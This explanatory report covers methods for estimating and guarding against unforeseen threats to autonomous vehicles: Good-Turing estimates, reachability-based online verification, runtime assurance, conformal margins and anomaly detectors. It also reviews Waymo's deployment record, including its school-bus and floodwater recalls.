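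Existing data can reveal some unlisted causes of failure. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), experts examined 62 scenes that a statistical test had selected because a perception system missed objects in them. They suggested a new cause in 33 of the scenes. One showed cars loaded on a trailer, which could plausibly confuse software that expects cars to have their wheels on the road. The experts also suspected labelling errors in that scene, which would be faults in the test data rather than threats to a vehicle. They could not explain the other 29 scenes, but the researchers do not rule out new causes in them.

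### Three kinds of ignorance

Testers may know about a threat but not how often it occurs. Black ice is an obvious danger to include in winter tests, but a company entering a new city may have little idea how many mornings a year its taxis will encounter it. More observation will improve the estimate.

In other cases, testers know every element of a scene but have never considered them together. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the taxi should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the taxi should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A simulator that includes people, poles and signs could produce both scenes, perhaps by chance. The test would still miss the problem unless somebody had specified a different response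 to each.

A threat may also involve something the model cannot represent. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations that tell drivers to give way to fighter jets. If a simulator has no aircraft on the ground, it will not produce this scene with any combination of speeds, distances and weather, however long it runs.

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) similarly distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, where people know what they are missing, from ontological uncertainty, where they don't. Gansch and Adee imagine observers who believe that the universe contains two planets. Each observation improves their estimates of the orbits, until a third planet disturbs those orbits and the observers have to rebuild their model. Gansch and Adee accept that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is blurred. New combinations of familiar things probably fall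 near that boundary.

Gansch and Adee recommend preventing uncertainty where possible, for example by restricting the operational design domain. Redundant sensors and similar precautions help with many unforeseen scenarios, but engineers can build in only what they know. For ontological uncertainty, they therefore have more confidence in observing the system in use and updating it.

### Estimating what has not appeared

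Testers can estimate how often new types of encounter will occur without knowing what those types are. The method is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

Suppose observers sort every encounter that a taxi has into types, such as "cyclist overtakes on the inside". If they estimate each type's probability by its share of the record, the shares add up to 100% and leave nothing for types they haven't seen. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the probability that belongs to the unseen types the missing probability mass. Good and Turing's estimate of it is:

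chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of encounters.

If the taxi has had 10,000 encounters and 12 types have appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

This works because the order of the encounters doesn't matter if they are independent and the world has not changed. Of the 10,000 encounters, only the twelve whose types the observers saw once would have been new if they had come last. The next encounter therefore has about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being new.

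The estimate is itself uncertain. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) cites a bound, due to Robbins, that puts the average squared error at no more than 1/n after n encounters, regardless of how many types exist. For 10,000 encounters, this guarantees only that the typical error is no more than one percentage point, which is eight times the estimate. The counts themselves usually give a narrower range. If another five types appear exactly twice, the standard error is approximately:

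√(12 + 2 × 5) / 10,000 = 0.047%.

That gives a 95% range of roughly 0.03% to 0.21%.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes related methods that estimate the number of unseen types. Chao's estimator gives a lower bound from the types seen once and twice. Here it is 12²/(2 × 5), so there are probably at least 14 unseen types. The Good-Toulmin estimator predicts how many new types will appear if testers collect t times as many encounters again:

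new types ≈ t × (types seen once) − t² × (types seen twice) + t³ × (types seen three times) − …

Suppose three types appear three times and two appear four times, and the testers ignore types that appear more often. They should then find about 12 − 5 + 3 − 2 = 8 new types in another 10,000 encounters. For another 30,000, the same method gives 36 − 45 + 81 − 162 = −90, which is impossible. The method works well until the record has doubled, but can become unstable beyond that.

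A new type may be harmless, so none of these figures is a failure rate. The same reasoning can give an estimate for area 3 if the observers also record how the taxi behaved. If it behaved dangerously in three of the 12 types seen once, the chance that the next encounter is both new and dangerous is about three in 10,000. With only three cases, the real figure could easily be twice as high, and the estimate doesn't measure how serious the consequences would be.

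### Encounters, places and labels

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that encounters are independent, that the world stays the same and that observers can recognise a new type. Unusual events in traffic often come in clusters, which violates the independence assumption. A carnival might give the taxi 30 encounters with people on stilts in one afternoon. Stilts would count as a type seen 30 times rather than once, so the surprising afternoon would add nothing to the estimate.

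*Forking* (2026) measured an error of this kind in text used to train language models. The researchers used one body of text to estimate how often a familiar sequence of words or word fragments would have a new continuation, then checked the estimates against other text. The estimates were 86% to 94% of the measured rates. They were also too low when the researchers split the original text in two, so differences between the two bodies of text were not the only cause. Taxi testers could reduce the effect of clusters by counting each type at most once a day and using days instead of encounters as the sample size.

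A new city brings a different mix of encounters. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, mention that many European city centres have separate bicycle lanes, while cars and bicycles mostly share the road in India. They warn that collecting more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios common in the mountains. The figure of one encounter in 833 applies only to the old city. The rate in the new city might be one in 20, and the testers would need a new sample to find out.

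The estimate also depends on how finely observers divide encounters into types. Suppose three of the 12 types seen once are a mattress, a ladder and a sofa in the road. If the observers relabel all three as "object in the road", that type appears three times, and the estimate falls from 0.12% to 0.09% even though the taxi is no better prepared.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show how large this effect can be. They sorted 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn by two people into 14 types by activity. Adding the tilt of the sensor raised the number of types to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. When they divided wearable-sensor data still more finely, about 95% of it belonged to types with fewer than five examples. They present their method as a Good-Turing framework, but they calculated these results from each type's share of the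 recordings, which gives unseen types a probability of zero. The 95% therefore measures how thinly the recordings were spread across types, not the chance of meeting a new type.

An adversary can violate all three assumptions. He can wait until after the test to introduce an attack, repeat it once it works, and disguise it as an ordinary sensor error so that observers count it as an existing type. The number of types seen once then gives no useful limit on what he might do.

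Applying the formula to simulated runs does not solve these problems either. If random scenarios from a simulator stop producing new types, the testers have probably seen most of what that simulator can generate, but they have learned nothing about threats it cannot generate, such as the fighter jets.

### Has the recorded traffic covered every type?

Hauer and colleagues treat the question as a coupon collector's problem, the problem of working out how many random draws it takes to complete a set. They sort recorded traffic into types of scenario and count how often each occurs. They then add an imaginary unseen type, with a probability they choose, and simulate random draws until every type has appeared. By repeating this many times, they find how many scenarios a collection needs for a 99% chance of including every type. If the real collection is already larger than that and has produced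 no new types, the testers can stop looking.

For an invented motorway with 45 known scenario types and an imaginary type that makes up one scenario in 10,000, testers would need 46,561 scenarios, so a collection of 50,000 would be large enough. If the imaginary type were ten times rarer, they would need more than half a million and would have to keep collecting.

With 15 known types instead of 45, the first answer was almost the same, 45,930, because the rarest type usually appears last. In such cases, the zero-failure formula gives nearly the same result without a simulation. For 99% confidence, it requires about 4.6 divided by the probability, or 46,000 scenarios. The simulation is more useful when several known types are also very rare, because any of them may be the last to appear.

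Hauer and colleagues state the result as a 99% probability that no such type exists, but strictly it means that a type at least that common would have had a 99% chance of appearing in the collection. The limit applies to each missing type separately, while the Good-Turing estimate covers all missing types together, so it is worth reporting both. Three of the four traffic distributions in the experiments were invented, and the fourth came from a study with only six types, so the results show how the calculation behaves but not whether any real list is complete.

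More recently, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the method to highD, the drone recordings of German motorways. They trained a neural network to sort the traffic into categories, which requires less expert judgement than labelling it by hand. They also varied the number of categories and found a trade-off between how well the categories fitted the traffic and how much data would be needed for completeness.

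The network assigns every scene to the nearest category, so this step cannot identify a scene that is unlike anything in the catalogue. Its only inputs are the vehicles' positions and speeds and the target vehicle's future behaviour, so it cannot distinguish a burning car stopped on the motorway from any other stationary car.

### Too many rare surprises

A common way to improve a self-driving car is to drive it until it fails, fix the fault and repeat. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that this may never make the car safe enough if surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution, where a great many events are each very unlikely but together happen too often to ignore.

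Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In both, the car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, so engineers who test it for a billion miles see about 1,000 surprises. The rows on types seen once and on fixes in the first world follow from his figures if surprises arrive independently and every fix works.

| | A few fairly common surprises | Many very rare surprises |
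|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one type | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Types seen during the test | Almost certainly all 100 | About 1,000, or 1% |
| Types seen exactly once | Probably none | About 990 |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | About 22 billion miles | 1.01 million miles |

In the second world, fixing 1,000 real faults makes the car only 1% safer. The engineers would have to test it for about 69 billion miles to halve the rate of surprises.

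The engineers could tell which world they were in before the test ended. After 100 million miles, they would have seen about 100 surprises in either case. In the first world, only about 37 types would have appeared exactly once, because many surprises would be repeats. In the second, nearly all 100 would be of different types. If the proportion of surprises that are new does not fall as testing continues, fixing them one at a time is unlikely to make the car much safer.

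Real roads probably have some common surprises and many rare ones, though Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on one of his slides. In his recent essay, he expects dealing with enough of the rare ones to easily take another decade, if it is possible at all. He adds that retraining may not fix even a known fault, and that the world keeps producing new surprises.

The calculation for the second world assumes that each fix cures only one type of surprise, but a good fix may cure many. If a taxi learns to stop for any solid object in its path, engineers don't need to teach it separately about mattresses, ladders and sofas. Suppose the 100,000 types fall into 200 groups of 500, and one fix covers a whole group. The taxi would meet each group about five times in a billion miles, so the engineers would miss fewer than 1% of the groups. The distance between surprises would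 then rise to about 150 million miles. With groups of ten, it would rise to only 1.1 million miles.

How much fixes help therefore depends largely on how well the system generalises. People can often generalise. Koopman describes driving towards a dog that was standing on its hind legs in the road, with a person at the roadside. He slowed down because the scene looked odd, then realised that a cable he could not see was stretched across his path and the dog was pulling on it.

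Software can fail on new variations of familiar things. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had not included rain or construction zones. In Go, KataGo lost few games to old attackers after nine rounds of training, but a new attacker could still beat it often. Neither example shows how well current driving software generalises. Testers could examine this by leaving a whole group, such as animals, out of the training data and then testing the taxi on that group. It would be encouraging if the taxi coped, but testers can only leave out groups they have thought of.

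### A claim with conditions

A company can make a limited claim about how often its taxi will meet an unlisted threat, but it cannot show that this will never happen. With the figures above, it might claim that no more than about 0.2% of encounters in this city between May and September will be of a type missing from its record. The claim should specify how the company defined the types, how it dealt with clusters of similar encounters, and which version of the software it tested. It should also exclude deliberate attacks, for which the company can state only how the taxi responded to the attacks it was tested against.

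The company can make a stronger claim if it fixes its list of types and then collects a fresh sample. If 10,000 independent encounters in that sample include no unlisted type, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that all unlisted types together make up less than about 0.03% of encounters. This result holds however many types exist, provided the observers recognise a new type when they see one.

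Such a claim needs a plan for noticing when its assumptions fail. Based on the original record, about 12 of the next 10,000 encounters should involve new types. More than about 23 would be hard to explain by chance and uncertainty in the estimate, and would suggest that the city has changed or that the encounters were not independent. The company could commit in advance to withdrawing the claim, restricting where the taxi drives and collecting a new sample if that happens. ISO 21448 already requires monitoring in service, which can include checking the estimate of remaining risk made at release, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*.

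Monitoring is most useful if the company responds before anyone is hurt. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) suggests a safety argument based on reporting unusual scenarios and acting on near misses before similar events cause a loss. It adds that the argument has to deal with edge cases that occur together. A power cut could darken traffic lights all over a city and put hundreds of taxis in the same unfamiliar situation within minutes. The other taxis could repeat the first one's mistake before the company had time to learn from it.

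## Can a system predict threats during operation and check its plan against them?

A check made while an autonomous system is running has to cover only the situation the system is in, whereas testing before release has to cover every situation it might meet, including those nobody has listed. Pek, Koschi and Althoff illustrate the difference in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* by counting traffic scenes. They describe a scene with 63 numbers: four for each of ten other road users, three for each of five lanes and eight for the car itself. If each number can take 20 values, there are 20⁶³, or about 10⁸², scenes. A car on the road is in only one of them at a time, and its sensors supply many of the 63 numbers.

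Engineers call this kind of check online verification. The system only has to work out where the things around the car could be during the next few seconds, whereas engineers making forecasts before release have to anticipate which threats exist.

### Every place a pedestrian could reach

A car's planner usually predicts the most likely path of each road user. Reachability analysis instead calculates every position that a road user could occupy, given its present position and speed and some stated limits on how it can move. In the method that Pek, Koschi and Althoff describe, the software repeats four steps:

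1. It calculates the region that each nearby road user could occupy at each moment of the next few seconds, allowing for errors in the sensor measurements.
2. It takes the first part of the path that the planner wants to follow and adds an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill or swerving onto a free shoulder.
3. It checks that the car, on this combined path, would never overlap any of the regions.
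4. If the check succeeds, the car follows the first part of the path and the software starts again. If it fails, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre from the previous round.

The last step works because the software has already checked the old manoeuvre against everything other road users could do, so the car never has to plan an escape during an emergency.

If a car travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it covers 10 metres before it starts to brake and another 33 metres (20²/(2 × 6)) while braking. It stops after 43 metres and 3.8 seconds (0.5 + 20/6). A pedestrian whose top speed is 2 metres a second can cover 7.7 metres in that time, and one who runs at 5 metres a second can cover 19 metres.

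Suppose the pedestrian is now 40 metres ahead of the car and 10 metres to one side of its path. If her assumed top speed is 2 metres a second, she cannot reach the path before the car has stopped, so the check succeeds. That guarantee holds only if she moves no faster than assumed. If she runs at 5 metres a second, she is in the path after two seconds, and the car could hit her at about 6 metres a second even if it begins its emergency stop when she begins to run.

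A higher limit would protect the runner, but it would make the region around every pedestrian about six times as large and block the car's path much more often. Looking further ahead has the same effect, because the regions grow until they cover the whole road. The software therefore checks only a short piece of the intended path, followed by an escape maneuver.

The software also assumes that drivers obey certain rules, such as not reversing and not moving into an oncoming lane. If a driver breaks one of these rules, the software drops that assumption for that driver, but this may happen too late. If an oncoming car crosses the centre line 20 metres away and both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, they meet in 0.7 seconds.

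### From recorded traffic to a test car

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2020) reports the best-known test of the method. The goal was "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. In critical city scenes recorded in real traffic, the car followed only safe paths, even when its planner ignored other road users.

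*Security software for autonomous vehicles*, an article from the team's university, the Technical University of Munich, explains that the team tested the software in simulations based on drives in the city. The software predicted movements three to six seconds ahead. To calculate quickly enough, it used simplified models of road users that could move more freely than real ones, so it overestimated the regions that real road users could reach.

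Outside experts were more cautious in *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, the Science Media Centre's collection of comments for journalists. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield objected that simulation leaves out unpredictable road surfaces and events. TUM reported that the safety software caused no loss of driving performance, but John McDermid of the University of York read one of the study's graphs as showing the car on an emergency path more than half the time. A car that brakes so often would be a nuisance and might be dangerous.

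Tests in a real car give a better idea of how often the method would interfere. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) describes earlier test drives at Carnegie Mellon University, in which Althoff took part. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff) reports 127 experiments with a BMW. In one, Pek and Althoff gave the car a deliberately bad planner that picked random speeds and swung from side to side, and they put a foam car in its lane. The safety software stopped the BMW in front of the foam car. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder.

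The BMW remained safe in all 127 experiments, but these did not test every assumption. In the pedestrian test, the researchers set the pedestrian's speed at 1.5 metres per second, below the software's limit of 2. The software also assumed that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 metres per second squared. By that assumption, a pedestrian who is standing still could cover only 4.3 metres in 3.8 seconds.

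To test the method in dense traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives of 17 kilometres near Munich with a person at the wheel. They then calculated whether the software would have accepted what the driver was doing. On the drive with the most interventions, it rejected 101 of 6,157 checks, or 1.64%. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Reason for the rejection | Checks | Justified, according to Pek and Althoff |
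|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| The car was too uncertain about its surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| The software did not know the right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The program that plans the escape failed to find one | 14 | No |
| A vehicle ahead drove off the edge of the map | 7 | No |

The 54 unjustified rejections were 0.87% of the checks, equivalent to about 12 seconds of a 23-minute drive. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. This disruption is much milder than McDermid feared, though a recording cannot show how the driver behind would have reacted to the braking. Adding the right-of-way rules to the software would remove most of the false alarms, but the car's safety would then depend on other drivers giving way.

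Speed is no longer the main obstacle. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) reports that a vehicle has 10 to 100 milliseconds before its next control decision, and Pek and Althoff's software took an average of 36 milliseconds for prediction and planning together. More recent work applies the approach to planners that are harder to verify in advance. *SanDRA* (2025) adds reachability checks and emergency plans to a language model that makes driving decisions. Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, calculate the regions fast enough to avoid a slow computation beforehand. Their method reduced safety violations by more than 99% in a racing simulation, and a model racing car completed their hardware experiments without crashing.

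### A simple controller that can take over

Online verification is one form of runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complex one is about to do something unsafe. A monitor watches the system and triggers the switch. Engineers can leave the complex controller unverified if they can verify the monitor, the simple controller and the switch, which is a smaller job. Pek, Koschi and Althoff considered their prototype modules, at a few thousand lines of code, short enough for tools that prove a program correct.

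The Department of Defense guidebook describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software that can steer the system into a fail-safe condition. It recommends the method partly to make testing safer. If a trusted controller can rescue a prototype drone, testers can try more aggressive manoeuvres and rarer conditions without losing the drone. They can also replace the software inside the wrapper with another program that uses the same connections. The wrapper records each anomaly, which helps testers find the cause.

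The guidebook lists extra complexity, computing time and verification work among the drawbacks, and describes defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time as a significant challenge. For example, a drone that has to stay inside a permitted area might fly towards the edge at 15 metres a second, take 0.2 seconds to switch controllers and then slow at 3 metres per second squared. It would have to start the switch at least 40.5 metres from the edge, or 78 metres if a heavy load halved its braking. Wind, battery charge and a damaged rotor would also change the distance. If the monitor uses too short a distance, the trusted controller takes over too late to stop the drone before the edge.

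A wrapper also needs correct information. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. McDermid pointed out that the checker would probably share the planner's sensors to save money, so both could act on the same wrong data. The method can avoid a man carrying a canoe without recognising him, so it is useful against some threats that nobody listed. But it calculates no region for an obstacle that the sensors miss, such as a cable.

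### Margins based on past errors

Reachability analysis protects against anything within the assumed limits, however unlikely. Conformal prediction offers a smaller margin based on the errors in earlier forecasts. Suppose the taxi's engineers measure the errors in 99 past forecasts of where a pedestrian would be one second later, and the 90th smallest is 0.8 metres. The taxi then keeps out of a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres around the next forecast position.

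If the next pedestrian is like the earlier ones, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th. This holds whether or not the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. For 99.9% confidence, the engineers would need at least 999 past errors, so margins for very rare events require a lot of data. The 90% is also an average over all forecasts, so the margin could be too small for most running children and still be large enough for 90% of forecasts overall.

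The margin can fail badly if conditions change, and the taxi may cause the change itself. Given a wider margin, the taxi leaves more room or slows down, and pedestrians respond by crossing sooner, so the old errors no longer describe their behavior. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) demonstrates this with a simulated car and a pedestrian who moves away when the car comes close. The forecasting program was deliberately designed to ignore that reaction. When the margin was calculated once and never updated, coverage (the share of cases in which the margin contained the pedestrian's movement) fell to nearly zero.

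Engineers can recalculate the margin after each change in the car's behaviour, but in the same experiment a simple version of this also had almost no coverage at first. The proposed remedy is to widen the margin in advance to allow for how much the pedestrian might react. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) also uses repeated recalibration, and reports success rates up to 9.6% better than other conformal methods in simulations with two or three road users. Both methods need a model of how strongly people react, which is another assumption to validate.

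Other methods adjust the margin while the system is moving. In a simplified version, a robot might widen its margin by 45 centimetres after each miss and narrow it by 5 centimetres after each success. These changes balance when one forecast in ten is a miss. *CoCoNav* (2026) uses a more elaborate version for robots in crowds, and limits the long-run share of misses under stated conditions. Even with that limit, misses can cluster dangerously over a short period. If the errors suddenly grew from less than 0.8 metres to 3 metres, the simplified rule would miss five times in a row before the margin was wide enough.

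### Noticing an unfamiliar input

A system can also look for signs that its current situation is unlike those it learned from. A detector gives each input a score for how unusual it is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The system can then slow down, call a person or hand over to its trusted controller.

Researchers often report the false-alarm rate at the threshold where a detector catches 95% of the unusual inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for systems trained by reinforcement learning, uses this measure with nine kinds of artificial anomaly. A perfect detector scores 0%, and one that guesses scores about 95%. The tests also rank detectors by how well they separate normal from unusual inputs across all thresholds. For eight of the nine anomalies, the top-ranked detector also had the fewest false alarms. For the ninth, a different detector had the fewest, so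 ranking first across all thresholds does not guarantee the best performance at the one engineers will use.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high for a vehicle. At ten inputs a second, a rate of 1% means a false alarm every ten seconds on average. If one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, there are about 100 false alarms for each unfamiliar input. To have fewer than one false alarm an hour, the taxi would need a rate below about 0.003%.

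The detection rate has a different weakness because testers choose the anomalies they measure it with. A detector that catches 95% of anomalies of nine known kinds may miss a tenth kind entirely. It may also miss a new combination of familiar things, such as a road worker holding a stop sign, and raise an alarm over something new but harmless, such as an odd hat.

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) monitors the errors in a car's forecasts instead of its raw inputs. One large error may be chance, so a monitor of this type collects evidence over several steps. Suppose the errors average 0.5 metres in normal traffic and 1 metre after conditions change. At each step, the monitor subtracts 0.75 metres from the error and adds the result to a running total. It resets the total to zero if it becomes negative and raises the alarm when it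 reaches 2 metres. After a change, the total grows by about 0.25 metres per step, so the alarm takes about eight steps, or 0.8 seconds at ten steps a second. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 11 metres in that time. Raising the threshold to 4 metres would make false alarms much rarer but double the delay.

### When the fallback causes trouble

All these methods make a system cautious, and how cautious it is depends on the limits that engineers choose. Suppose the pedestrian from the earlier example stands 3 metres from the car's path. If she could immediately move at 2 metres a second, she would reach the path in 1.5 seconds. At 20 metres a second, the car needs 43 metres to stop, and would take 2.2 seconds to cover that distance without braking. For part of the approach, it could neither stop in time nor be sure of getting past before she reached its path. To avoid this, it would have to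 slow to about 12 metres a second beforehand, even ignoring its own length.

With Pek and Althoff's limit on acceleration, she would need 3.2 seconds, and the car could pass without slowing. People usually reach walking speed within two or three steps, which is faster than that limit allows. The company has to choose between a taxi that slows down for many people on the pavement and one whose guarantee doesn't cover some ordinary movements. Benjamin Heydecker of University College London attributed the slow, stop-and-go driving in the 2020 study to a lack of the anticipation human drivers use. Conformal margins can restore some of that anticipation, but their guarantee allows a certain share of misses instead of covering every permitted movement.

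The fallback also has to end somewhere safe. Harold Thimbleby of Swansea University objected that a stationary car is not always safe, for example on a British motorway. An aeroplane cannot stop in flight. A fixed-wing cargo drone might circle while it waits for help, but at 60 metres a second and a 30-degree bank, it needs a circle about 1.3 kilometres across, and it can circle only until its fuel runs out. Its fallback therefore has to include a route to a landing site, and the monitor has to act while the drone can still reach one.

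An adversary can exploit the fallback even when it works as designed. If a driverless taxi always stops when somebody steps towards the kerb, two people can hold it in place by taking turns. A robber may be able to stop a driverless lorry on a quiet road just by putting a dummy in front of it. Jamming a drone's satellite signal could send it home along a route where an opponent is waiting.

The Pentagon guidebook also counts runtime assurance as a security measure, because the wrapper can check commands and override corrupted code. But an attacker may still be able to trigger the wrapper easily from outside. A team playing the attacker should therefore try to make the system stop or turn back, as well as crash, and record how little equipment this takes. The engineers may then have to accept a slower response to tricks that need little equipment, or give the system several fallbacks, each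 verified separately, so that the attacker cannot predict which one it will use.

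## What have deployed vehicles shown about the predictions made before release?

Driverless taxis have carried passengers long enough for outsiders to compare some of their developers' expectations with what happened on the road. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020.

### Replaying fatal crashes

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. They then replaced a human driver in each simulated crash with Waymo's software. For some crashes they ran two simulations, one replacing the driver who started the crash and the other replacing the driver who had to respond.

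| Driver that the software replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The software avoided 84 of the 91 simulated crashes, or 92%. In the three crashes that did not change, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

Drivers who start crashes are often speeding, drunk or running a red light, so software that replaces them and obeys the law removes the cause. This makes its perfect score in that role less surprising. Replacing the driver who has to respond is harder, because the other driver still makes the original mistake. Even 52 successes out of 52 would be consistent with failure in about 6% of similar crashes, according to the zero-failure formula.

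The study also began with crashes that human drivers had caused, so it could count deaths the software might have prevented but not new ones it might cause. Because Waymo published it after the Phoenix service had opened, it is more a test of the software in simulation than a forecast made before release.

### The fleet's record

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars up to January 2025 with those of human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). This fits the Chandler results, because many intersection crashes start with somebody running a light or failing to give way.

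Waymo's later claims are stronger. In late 2025 it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). By September 2026 it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars have driven 170 million miles without a driver, and that Waymo claims they are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. These news reports give no confidence intervals. At the 2013 American death rate, human drivers would have had fewer than two deaths over 170 million miles, which is too short a distance to show whether the taxis cause fewer deaths.

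Outside analyses have mostly supported the general conclusion that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. NPR mentions two that agree, by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which showed that crashes per mile were falling. The number of accidents in Los Angeles had still tripled in a year because Waymo had put more cars on the road.

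These checks depend on crash reports that the companies file themselves. The human benchmark is also disputable because it includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, and a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Accounting for these problems might reduce Waymo's advantage, but seems unlikely to eliminate such a large one.

A low crash rate is weaker evidence about Waymo's simulations than about its service as a whole, because it also reflects other precautions, such as keeping taxis off the road in bad weather and employing people to help them remotely. The simulator could also have overestimated crashes at intersections and underestimated them at roadworks, with the two errors cancelling out in the total. To check the simulator, outsiders would need a forecast for each type of scenario, dated before release, and Waymo does not appear to have published one.

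### School buses

Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. Waymo's software has a feature that keeps its taxis from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describes how this feature failed. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the taxis predicted what other road users would do. After the release, some taxis that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its red lights were still flashing.

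The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault between 25 September and 14 November, or about one every four days. According to NHTSA, the fleet drove about two million miles a week, which works out at one citation for every 1.2 million miles. A test programme of 100,000 miles would probably have missed the fault, but a stopped school bus is easy to create in simulation.

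The scenario was foreseeable, because every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana nevertheless called a September incident an "edge case", Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. The recall report does not describe Waymo's tests before the August release. According to the report, Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation".

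Waymo believed that its software correction made its taxis better than human drivers around school buses, according to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, counted a 20th citation on 1 December (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Waymo then tested its software with the district's buses. By mid-January the district had confirmed 24 violations (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026).

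One of these later incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a taxi that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January. The taxi asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A simulation of the software alone could have counted this as a success, because the taxi stopped and asked for help.

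In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the taxi only slowed down and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later. Another Waymo taxi had to be pulled out of high water in the same city on 4 April, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Waymo filed a recall for 3,791 vehicles to address the software's decision to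 keep driving after detecting the water.

Waymo had already considered floods when it announced its World Model in February 2026. The generated scenes in the announcement included a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it (Waymo, 2026). The announcement is not evidence that Waymo tested its taxis in that scene, and the scene does not cover flooding on a fast road.

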